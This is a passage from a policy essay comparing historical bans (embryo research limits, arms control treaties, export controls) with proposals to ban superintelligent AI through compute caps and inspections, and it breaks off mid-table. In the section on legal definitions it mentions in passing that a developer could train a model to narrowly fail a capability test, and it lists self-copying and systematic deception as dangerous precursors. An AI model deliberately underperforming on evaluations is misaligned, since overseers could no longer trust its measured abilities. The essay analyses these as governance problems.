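The HFEA considered two objections to extending the limit. Some people oppose all embryo research. Others, according to the HFEA, accept the research but want scientists to do more work on the first 14 days before asking for a longer limit. The second objection seems reasonable while so few laboratories can reach day 14, although experiments in the second week can't show how the heart forms in the fourth.

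It is hard to tell what the public thinks about extending the limit. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes a study whose participants largely favoured more research, though some worried that it could lead to genetically altered people. Right To Life UK, an anti-abortion group, said that respondents to the HFEA's own consultation overwhelmingly opposed looser safeguards on embryo experiments, and accused the HFEA of ignoring them. People with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation, so those respondents may not be typical of the public. The Nuffield Council has since held a more careful exercise, including a summit of more than 100 people chosen to be broadly representative of the population. It planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026, but says it will set out the options without backing one.

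Only Parliament can change the British limit, as the HFEA acknowledges, and Parliament has not done so. The Dutch government also kept its limit at 14 days after the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises it, recommended 28 in 2023. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to relax a different restriction, which will let scientists create embryos for research. Until now they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which are already too old to show what happens in the first hours and days. They still may not keep an embryo beyond 14 days or place a research embryo in a womb.

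Darroch (2026), in *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*, quotes Ilse Bezaan, a senator from the far-right PVV, who warned against opening "the door to a sliding scale". The Dutch ban on creating embryos did end after more than twenty years, but lawmakers had called it temporary and meant to review it from the beginning. The bill's sponsors, Paternotte and Wendel (2026), told the Senate in *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag* that they had found no EU country with a limit longer than 14 days.

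### Models without fertilisation

Scientists can now make structures that resemble embryos without using an egg or sperm. Human stem cells put together under the right conditions arrange themselves much as they would in an early embryo. In 2021 two teams, one in Texas and one in Australia, reported blastoids, which look like embryos five or six days old. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's laboratory in Israel described a model that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days of growth.

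Counting days from fertilisation doesn't work for these embryo models, because they aren't made by fertilisation and may start partway through development. Some also lack the cells that would form a placenta, so they could show features of a three-week embryo without being able to grow into a fetus.

British law leaves embryo models largely unregulated, and researchers follow a voluntary code published in 2024. Australian law covers any human entity that could develop as far as the primitive streak, however it was created. The Australian regulator decided that blastoids, a type of embryo model, met this definition and needed a licence. According to the Nuffield Council, this decision effectively halted research on models in Australia. The council wants the British Parliament to state that models are not embryos, ban anyone from implanting them in a person or an animal, and test lighter forms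 of oversight.

A Dutch government bill, which reached the Senate in June 2026, takes a middle course. A model would count as an embryo only if it fully mimicked an ordinary one, according to a Tweede Kamer (2026) document, and most existing models don't. For those that do, the bill adjusts the count:

days allowed = 14 − estimated age of the equivalent embryo when the structure forms

A model that starts out resembling a five-day embryo could therefore grow for nine days. Researchers would have to justify the estimated age in advance, using the model's shape and the genes active in its cells. This is sensible, but it loses much of what Warnock liked about the rule, because people could no longer check compliance just by counting to 14. They would need an embryologist to say whether a cluster of cells is equivalent to day five or day seven.

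If an embryo is defined by what it could become, the only conclusive test of a model would be to put it in a woman's womb, which nearly everyone wants to forbid. In 2023 Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed indirect tests, such as whether human models develop in the dish as reliably as real embryos, and whether similar animal models can produce live, fertile animals. No animal model has done so yet. When Chinese scientists transferred monkey blastoids to monkeys, some of the animals showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus developed.

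The International Society for Stem Cell Research avoided part of this difficulty when it updated its guidelines on embryo models in 2025. The guidelines prohibit transferring any human embryo model to a womb, or growing one to the point where it might survive as a baby. The first prohibition, like the bans on human cloning, doesn't depend on an estimate of what the model could have become.

### Erosion or open revision?

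One could conclude that the 14-day rule lasted only while it did not constrain research. Calls to change it began when experiments first came near the limit, and the main professional society dropped its prohibition five years later. Scientists who want to do the forbidden research are among the strongest advocates of change. A 28-day limit might not last either. Nobody can yet grow a human embryo for close to 28 days, so the new limit would at first constrain researchers little, as the old one did in 1990, and they could ask for another extension once they approached it.

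The 14-day limit was always a compromise between respect for the embryo and the benefits of research. While research beyond day 14 was impossible, the limit prevented no useful work. It is reasonable for lawmakers to reconsider the compromise now that such research is possible. So far, advocates of a longer limit have worked in public, through regulators and parliaments that are free to refuse them. No laboratory is known to have deliberately kept a human embryo past the limit.

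The timing of the calls fits both explanations, so it does little to decide between them. Legislatures' actions are better evidence, and they favour open revision. Ten years after the 2016 experiments, no country with a 14-day law appears to have lengthened the limit, and the Dutch government kept its limit against expert advice. The reasons for change also differ from those in the case of American computer exports, where officials kept raising the limits because faster machines had become too common to control. A 14-day embryo is the same as it was in 1984, and a regulator can still count the days. Parliament can therefore reject a 28-day limit and expect the existing rule to keep working, at least for ordinary embryos.

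This evidence is still fairly weak, because only a few laboratories have been able to break the rule, and they have not been able to for long. If a privately funded American laboratory grew embryos to day 16 with only its own institution's approval and no public debate, that would look like erosion of the limit. So would scientists moving their work to countries without a limit, or building models that are effectively embryos. If a parliament considered and rejected an extension, and its scientists kept stopping at day 14 when they could easily continue, that would be strong evidence that the limit can last under pressure. If Britain adopted the 28-day limit, the clearest test would come when laboratories approached day 28 and Parliament had to decide whether its reasons for stopping there still applied.

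## Which of these lines held, and what explains it?

The table below applies the four tests to each regime. The entries are rough judgements, and a question mark means the evidence is too thin or disputed for confidence.

| Regime | Did those bound comply? | Timely detection? | Did the wording last? | Did permitted uses flourish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Literally | Yes | No | Yes |
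| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| German aircraft, 1922–26 | Evaded abroad | Partly (?) | No | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly | Mixed | Mostly | Yes |
| Iran's enrichment caps | Until 2019 | Yes | Yes (?) | Only on a small scale |
| Computer exports | Mostly (?) | Often late | No | Yes |
| Encryption exports | Mixed (?) | Unknown (?) | No | Weakened |
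| AI chips for China | Smuggling, extent unclear (?) | Often late | No | Yes (?) |
| Machine guns | Registered owners did | Poor for converted guns | Partly | Yes |
| Dangerous virus research | Unknown (?) | Unknown (?) | No | Hampered (?) |
| Human cloning | Yes (?) | Untested | Mostly | Yes |
| Heritable editing | One known violator (?) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 14-day rule | Yes (?) | Untested | Not for embryo models | Yes |

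No regime clearly passes all four tests. Permitted uses did well in most cases, while only two regimes get a plain "yes" for detection.

The differences in the wording column depend largely on what each line restricted. All four limits on how powerful a product could be (aircraft, computers, encryption and AI chips) went out of date or encouraged manufacturers to design around them. Limits on things engineers can't speed up, such as the days of an embryo's growth, lasted better, and so did bans on a purpose or a physical act. But good wording doesn't ensure compliance, as the Soviet Union showed by violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

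### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), offers the best-developed theory of why governments manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. The theory focuses on a technology's distinguishability, meaning how easily its military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones, and its integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

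Distinguishability depends on whether a technology's military and civilian versions look different, whether factories make them differently, whether armies deploy them in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell the two apart, the more monitoring a government needs to be sure that a rival isn't cheating. In the 1920s spies could count battleships from outside a shipyard, but inspectors have to go inside an enrichment plant to learn what it is making.

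The more closely a technology is integrated with a country's other weapons and industries, the more inspectors can learn beyond what they came to check. Inspectors at a nuclear plant find out little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors at a drone factory might discover weaknesses in the army's other drones, or trade secrets that would help a foreign competitor.

The two features give four combinations:

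| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement with limited inspection or none (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement with intrusive inspection (nuclear material) | Worst prospects (cyber weapons, drones) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination a "dead zone", because governments need intrusive inspections there but can't safely accept them.

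A technology's military and civilian forms can become easier to tell apart, as long-range missiles and space rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still lifted off from well-known sites above ground. The United States could now distinguish them without inspectors, so it stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

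Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses were using satellites for many more purposes. American officials also feared that inspections would reveal too much.

### The dataset

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They compiled their list from existing ones and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They rated each technology high or low on each of the two features and studied what negotiators had attempted. Some technologies changed enough over time to count as more than one case, which made 29 cases in all.

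Both cases in the most favourable group, missiles from 1970 and early space technology, led to agreements. The dead zone contained five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Another six technologies were hard to distinguish but had few military uses. Among these, nuclear, chemical and early biological technology led to agreements, while early firearms, early rockets and hypersonic vehicles did not. The other 16 cases, mostly conventional weapons, were easy to distinguish but widely used. In eight of them, states agreed on limits and relied on their own intelligence services to check compliance.

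The theory describes the effect of technology with everything else held equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the balance of power, domestic politics and other factors also affect whether states agree.

Vaynman and Volpe left out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. Including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because most would have landed in the dead zone without an agreement, and rivals had little reason to limit them anyway. Leaving them out was sensible, but Vaynman and Volpe are wrong that nobody made or seriously considered international agreements on such technologies. CoCom's members restricted computer exports for decades. CoCom was an agreement among suppliers rather than between rivals, but Vaynman and Volpe count other supplier groups as arms control.

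### How inspection can endanger the inspected state

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) look more closely at the danger of being inspected. They ask why rivals spend so much on weapons when both would be better off agreeing to spend less. Fear of cheating only partly explains this, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

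In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and the other is watching it. A deal can deter cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. G is how much better off the cheating state is if it succeeds than if the deal collapses. S is what the two states together save by keeping the deal, which is also the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance. The discount factor δ makes later gains count slightly less. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating.

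Suppose a secret effort costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 100, and the deal saves 20. Ignoring the discount, the watching state needs at least a 39% chance of detecting the effort. If success is worth 200, that minimum rises to 94%.

More intrusive inspections are more likely to detect cheating. Beyond some point, though, they reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking, or by arming itself, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

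Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. To convince the United States, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Full inspections might therefore have led to Saddam's death, but refusing them made it look as if he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without endangering Saddam. That seems too confident, because many American officials wanted him gone for other reasons too.

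Between the world wars, British officials feared instead that inspections of Britain's forces would reveal its dangerously low stocks of war material and show France how little it could rely on British promises of protection. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem because governments could count large warships without inspectors.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower access. American negotiators had devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

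The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. So the problem arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history, but we can't infer from this figure how much of that money an agreement would have saved.

### Testing the theory against the table

The theory fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty well, because nuclear plants need to be inspected but hold few other military secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal nuclear trade secrets, but raised no concern about wider military secrets.

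The theory's ratings alone would not have predicted that the chemical convention would have inspectors and the biological one wouldn't. Vaynman and Volpe rate modern chemical and biological technology the same: uses as weapons are few, civilian uses are many, and the two are hard to tell apart. They attribute the different outcomes to the positions of the two industries. Chemical companies were used to government inspections and by the 1990s had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor, whereas biotechnology companies had many. This is plausible, but they had to study the negotiations to learn it.

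The interwar limits on aircraft are a bigger problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe class military and civilian aircraft as easy to distinguish, but officials at the time thought they were hard to tell apart. Coe and Vaynman document that British officials worried about the "narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and that the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft for the same reason. A single rating for a century of aircraft probably obscures a large change, since airliners and fighters have much less in common now than they did in 1922.

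Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the missile agreement of the 1970s, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. An American intelligence estimate from 1971 supports the second view, because it describes the physical differences between the rockets. Still, both changes happened over the same few years, and either would have made an agreement easier to check.

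Neither study explains very well why agreements end. Inspectors could check Iran's enrichment caps, but the United States left the deal anyway. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the 1987 missile treaty and two agreements on conventional forces and surveillance flights in Europe were abandoned, and that Russia stopped participating in the transparency measures of another nuclear treaty in 2023. The weapons had not become harder to identify. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes adversaries more willing to reach an agreement. If so, governments might control a technology in one decade and fail to in the next, even if the technology stays the same.

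Cloning, embryo research and domestic gun law fall outside the theory, which is about weapons and agreements between states. Integration matters much less in these cases, because a government that inspects its own clinics and gun shops isn't giving secrets to an enemy. Distinguishability still helps to explain why an edited child or a converted pistol is harder to detect than a clone. But it doesn't explain why so many people buy conversion devices and almost nobody tries to clone a human being.

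### Rival explanations

**Weak demand.** Many bans may hold because few people want what they forbid. This probably best explains why the bans on cloning held, and why the 14-day rule held in the years before 2016, when nobody could have broken it. It also helps explain why the United States accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American officials assumed that the Soviet Union, like the United States, had little use for the weapons and so little reason to cheat.

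The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, goes further and dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. This claim is hard to refute, because whenever a state gives up a weapon, one can say that the weapon wasn't critical. Chemical arsenals are some evidence against it, since governments paid to make and store them for decades before destroying them. But by the 1990s armies had protective suits and accurate conventional weapons, so gas was worth less to them than it had been in 1917.

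**Moral taboo.** Governments that use poison gas usually deny it, as Assad's did, which suggests that they expect to be condemned. But a taboo can lead a government to hide a weapons programme instead of ending it. Shame or fear of exposure led the Soviet Union to hide the biological weapons work it ran through Biopreparat.

Norms among scientists have sometimes worked better. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how biologists in the 1970s voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories everywhere respected the pause. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules and let the research continue. Scientists gave up little, because they expected to resume the experiments. They agreed much less about heritable editing. After He Jiankui's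 experiment, many leading scientists opposed calls for a formal moratorium.

**Scarce materials.** Vermeer finds that physical things are much easier to control than knowledge or software, and the table mostly supports this. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the 1934 gun law worked while machine guns came from a few factories, but officials could not stop people from copying encryption software. But scarcity can disappear, as it did when ordinary processors caught up with supercomputers. It also isn't always enough. Although advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, smugglers still got them into China.

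**Acceptable substitutes.** A ban is easier to obey if people can get most of what they want another way. Couples who can't conceive have IVF, American gun owners can buy semiautomatic rifles, and most stem-cell scientists no longer need cloned embryos. This explanation overlaps with weak demand, because a good substitute reduces demand for the forbidden thing. But it is more useful to policymakers, because governments can sometimes supply the substitute, as the parties to the Iran deal promised to do with fuel for the Tehran reactor.

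Some of these lines held partly because powerful states enforced them. American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons after both had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But powerful states enforce selectively. Russia protected Syria over chemical weapons, and the United States arranged an exemption for India from nuclear export rules. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) helps to explain why. Governments pursue arms control for three purposes, often several at once: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. A state that supports a ban partly for advantage has less reason to enforce it against a friend.

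No single explanation fits every regime in the table. Weak demand seems to account for the best compliance records, and scarcity seems to matter most when somebody badly wants what is banned. But 14 regimes are too few to settle the question, because the technology theory and these five rivals can combine in 64 ways (2⁶) even if each is treated as either present or absent.

### Studies of restraint across many technologies

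Other researchers have looked for lessons in a wider range of cases. How they chose those cases affects what one can conclude from them.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been compiling a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started. He concludes that restraint is more common than people think. The motives range from concern about risk to cost and bureaucratic infighting, and Maas describes the cases as candidates that need more study. Such a list can show that restraint happens, but measuring how often would also require a matching list of technologies that people went ahead and built.

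The research group AI Impacts set a stricter condition in its work on "technological temptations", looking for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back or moved slowly. Its first studies, by Jeffrey Heninger, covered geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In a 2023 summary, AI Impacts put the value at stake in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but said it was unclear who could have captured it, so the temptation for any one company or government may have been much smaller. The group found that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulators back them up. Three hand-picked cases are too few to show how often this happens.

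Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and partly because they differ from one another. This tests popular analogies well, but it leaves out technologies that nobody had proposed. Of the studies described here, Vaynman and Volpe's comes closest to covering every relevant case, but only because it is limited to weapons.

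### What the record leaves out

Restraint looks rarer than it is because some successful bans are easy to overlook. People are less likely to remember a dangerous weapon that was designed but never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if its makers gave it up for other reasons.

Secret violations make a ban look more successful than it is. In 1985 the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked much more successful in this table than it does now, because the Soviet Biopreparat program was still hidden. Cloning and heritable editing have question marks because violations of those bans may also be hidden.

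Governments also choose which bans to accept. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most require little more than what states would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore be better evidence that the promises were modest than that treaties change behaviour.

The hardest problem is that many bans never faced a cheap and profitable version of what they forbid. Suppose half of all bans cover things almost nobody wants and always hold, while the other half cover tempting things and hold 30% of the time. Overall, 65% of bans would hold, but using that rate to forecast a ban on something people badly wanted would more than double its real chance of 30%. These figures are invented, but the table has a similar mixture of bans.

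Computers, strong encryption and devices for converting pistols became cheap while many people wanted them, and none of the original limits on them held. These are only three cases, and foreign suppliers also put pressure on the export limits for computers and encryption.

Lasers designed to blind soldiers are a partial counterexample. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale in 1995, when governments agreed to ban them, and as far as anyone knows, no army has since made them a standard weapon. But armies had limited reason to want them, because rifles could already put enemy soldiers out of action.

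## How do proposals for tool-only AI draw their line, and which precedents do they use?

Proposals to ban the most dangerous AI and leave the rest legal borrow from many of these regimes, including some whose limits failed. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes regulating AI systems according to their abilities and capping the computing power used for them. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban in one sentence and leaves the details to governments. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty with numerical limits, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit best known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

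### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's main concern is AI that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, or if somebody can easily make it do so. Strong generality means handling a wide range of tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable, but both are narrow.

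The rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk, possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
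| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A stricter safety case, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Over either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

Engineers measure an AI model's computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any model had used when he wrote. He would cap a running model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Governments would raise the caps only by international agreement.

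Aguirre's detailed plan is therefore more permissive than his call to stop building such systems suggests. A company could legally build an AI with all three properties if it stayed under the caps and satisfied the regulator. Aguirre hopes liability would deter companies from doing so until they could make such a system controllable. Developers would have to pay for any harm it caused, even without proof of carelessness, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control.

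Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* would keep many kinds of AI legal, including bidding bots, small language models, scientific programs and even very knowledgeable systems that only answer questions. People would have to make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would need a guaranteed maximum failure rate, as safety engineers require in other fields. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that slower progress on cures for diseases would be a real drawback.

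This line has the same weakness as machine gun law, because people can convert a permitted system into a restricted one. A language model that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody connects it to software that carries out its answers and returns the results. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a model without strong autonomy, but within weeks of its release in 2023 a programmer had used it to build an agent called Auto-GPT, which often got stuck. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He would therefore count a system as passive only if it stayed so "even under modest modification". Courts would probably find "modest" about as hard to apply as "readily" in the new state laws on convertible pistols.

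His precedents vary in quality. He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and he proposes an international agency modelled on the IAEA. He thinks chips are even easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build in hardware that disables a chip unless it regularly receives permission to run. For liability he cites the law on transporting explosives, poisons and radioactive waste. The legal mechanism is a good match, but although a court can make a trucking company pay for a spill, no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale he fears.

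Aguirre also says that armies probably could develop cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but have chosen not to. This is weak evidence of restraint, because nobody has a safe way to clone a person and an army would have to wait about eighteen years for the soldiers to grow up. He concedes that the record of stopping major powers from developing technologies they strongly want isn't great.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

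The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to its introduction, AI tools may bring health and prosperity. The statement cites no precedents and doesn't specify how to measure superintelligence or who would decide that the two conditions had been met.

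The closest precedent is a statement on heritable genome editing. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. The organisers could not enforce this, and within three years He Jiankui had used edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

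The two statements differ in how clearly they identify the forbidden act. A doctor who transfers an edited embryo knows she is doing so if she has been told it was edited, but an AI company may not know whether its next model will be superintelligent until it has trained the model.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

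The ban would start at a limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, which several companies had already exceeded. The model underlying DeepSeek's R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They count between 50 and 100 models above their limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

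Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Running at a realistic speed, an undeclared cluster just under the limit would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, where the monitored range begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where the banned range begins.

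The draft would also restrict research, because better methods would let people build a more capable model with the same computation. The restrictions would cover improvements to the training of general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would stay legal, and the parties would encourage it. A technical body could let developers of self-driving cars or medical technology exceed the training limit under supervision.

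The draft includes precedents for every article. The table lists some of the main ones, with a judgement on where each comparison is loose.

| Provision | Precedent cited | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | The 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | That cap measured the explosion itself, whereas FLOP are a proxy for what a model can do |
| Cap below the level of existing models | The 1922 naval treaty, under which navies scrapped large warships | People can copy a model, and the draft leaves existing ones in use |
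| Declaring and consolidating chips | The 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles | Ordinary businesses don't use nuclear missiles |
| Controls on chip sales | CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group | CoCom could not stop computers from becoming cheap and common |
| Limits on research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Nuclear research was already secret, while much AI research is public |
| Force as a last resort | The 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites | The strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's uranium |

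Under the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons or bomb material is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document. Officials decide what people may publish. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional protection of speech.

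Born secrecy would be much harder to apply to AI, because a law could make new discoveries secret but not the methods people already know. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

The draft models its challenge inspections on those in the chemical convention but makes them much easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the draft, every member of its executive council would have to approve, and the first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Both countries would still have their own intelligence services and regular access to declared data centres, but challenge inspections are mainly for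 finding undeclared ones.

Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work. The distinction matters for one of their own examples, American controls on encryption, which people evaded by printing source code in books.

### What kinds of line are these?

Aguirre's three properties draw the line by what an AI can do. The closest precedent is probably the federal definition of a machine gun, which also depends on function and is also meant to cover items that people can convert into the banned form. The comparison is loose because an examiner can fire a gun and count the shots, while someone has to choose the experts and the tasks before deciding whether an AI matches human experts across a broad range of tasks.

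The Statement also draws its line by function, but it gives no test for whether a system crosses that line. Its condition for lifting the ban is closer to a standard than a precise rule, since somebody would have to judge what counts as a consensus.

The computing limits in the other two proposals are proxy thresholds. MIRI's limits work together much as Iran's enrichment caps did, since the limit on unmonitored chips determines how long a secret violation would take. But the share of uranium-235 in a sample is a good guide to what the uranium can be used for, whereas two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability. American limits on computer exports are a closer match in this respect because they also relied on a rough measure of computing power.

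The draft's rules on research most closely resemble the American virus policy of July 2026. Both ban one category of research and supervise another, and both depend on predicting what research will lead to. Reviewers would probably disagree about AI research too, since a faster way to train a medical model, for example, might also work for a general-purpose one.

### Can a law ban an outcome?

Some campaigners would define the forbidden AI as any system that could lead to human extinction. Critics object that a law has to apply before the harm, and a court could confirm that a system met this definition only when it was too late. They want lawmakers to name precursors instead, as nuclear controls do with fissile material. These precursors include a system's ability to copy itself to other computers without help, to acquire money and computing power, or to deceive people systematically.

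They also worry that companies might treat fines as a cost of doing business. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but enforces these bans mainly with fines. Aguirre proposes criminal liability for executives partly to address this.

The nuclear comparison is somewhat oversimplified. Inspectors use 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as benchmarks for deciding how much missing material matters. Critics cite these amounts as strict limits, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't ban owning more, and Japan lawfully has tonnes of plutonium. The comparison still supports the broader point, because inspectors monitor the material without waiting for someone to build a bomb.

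One reply is that courts apply broad standards all the time. Juries decide whether a killer was reckless, and American drug law covers substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. Since 2013, British tax officials have been able to cancel the tax benefit of abusive schemes that comply with the letter of the law. A broad standard also makes it riskier for a company to approach the line. But tax officials can recover the money afterwards, whereas nobody can undo the release of an uncontrollable AI. These examples therefore support broad wording only if a regulator can use it to stop a project early.

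Precise lists also encourage companies to redesign their products to avoid a ban. In 1994 Congress banned certain semiautomatic rifles, partly by naming models and partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed enough of the listed features to comply and sold very similar rifles. An AI company could likewise keep a model's training just under a computing limit, or train the model to narrowly fail a test for a listed ability.

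Another problem with tests of ability is that they usually require a trained model. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can reliably predict this beforehand. The amount of computation is a much cruder guide to danger, but a regulator can estimate it before training begins.

The draft combines a definition based on capability with limits on training. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody could safely test. It then presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the model could do. This seems a good answer to the legal objection, though the presumption would also cover some harmless projects. In an emergency, the technical body could change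 the limits immediately for up to thirty days, which would help against developers who redesign their systems to get around them.

### What governments have adopted

By early December 2026 no government or treaty body had adopted any of these three lines as a ban. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence had not become law. Aguirre complains that the EU's AI Act does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk or prevent companies from developing it, and that it exempts military AI.

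Some governments do use computing thresholds for purposes short of a ban. The EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, and it requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report on models above 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California passed a law that year requiring large developers of models above 10²⁶ to publish their safety plans. Like the tonnages in the chemical convention, these thresholds determine which companies have extra duties. A company that meets those duties may build a model as large as it likes.

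## In what ways may AI differ from the precedents?

Critics of the tool-only proposals often say that AI is too unlike uranium, nerve gas or cloned embryos for earlier bans to teach us much. Some of the differences they name are well measured, while others are guesses about systems nobody has built. AI also differs in ways that would make it easier to control.

| Difference | Effect on a partial ban | What the claim rests on |
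|---|---|---|
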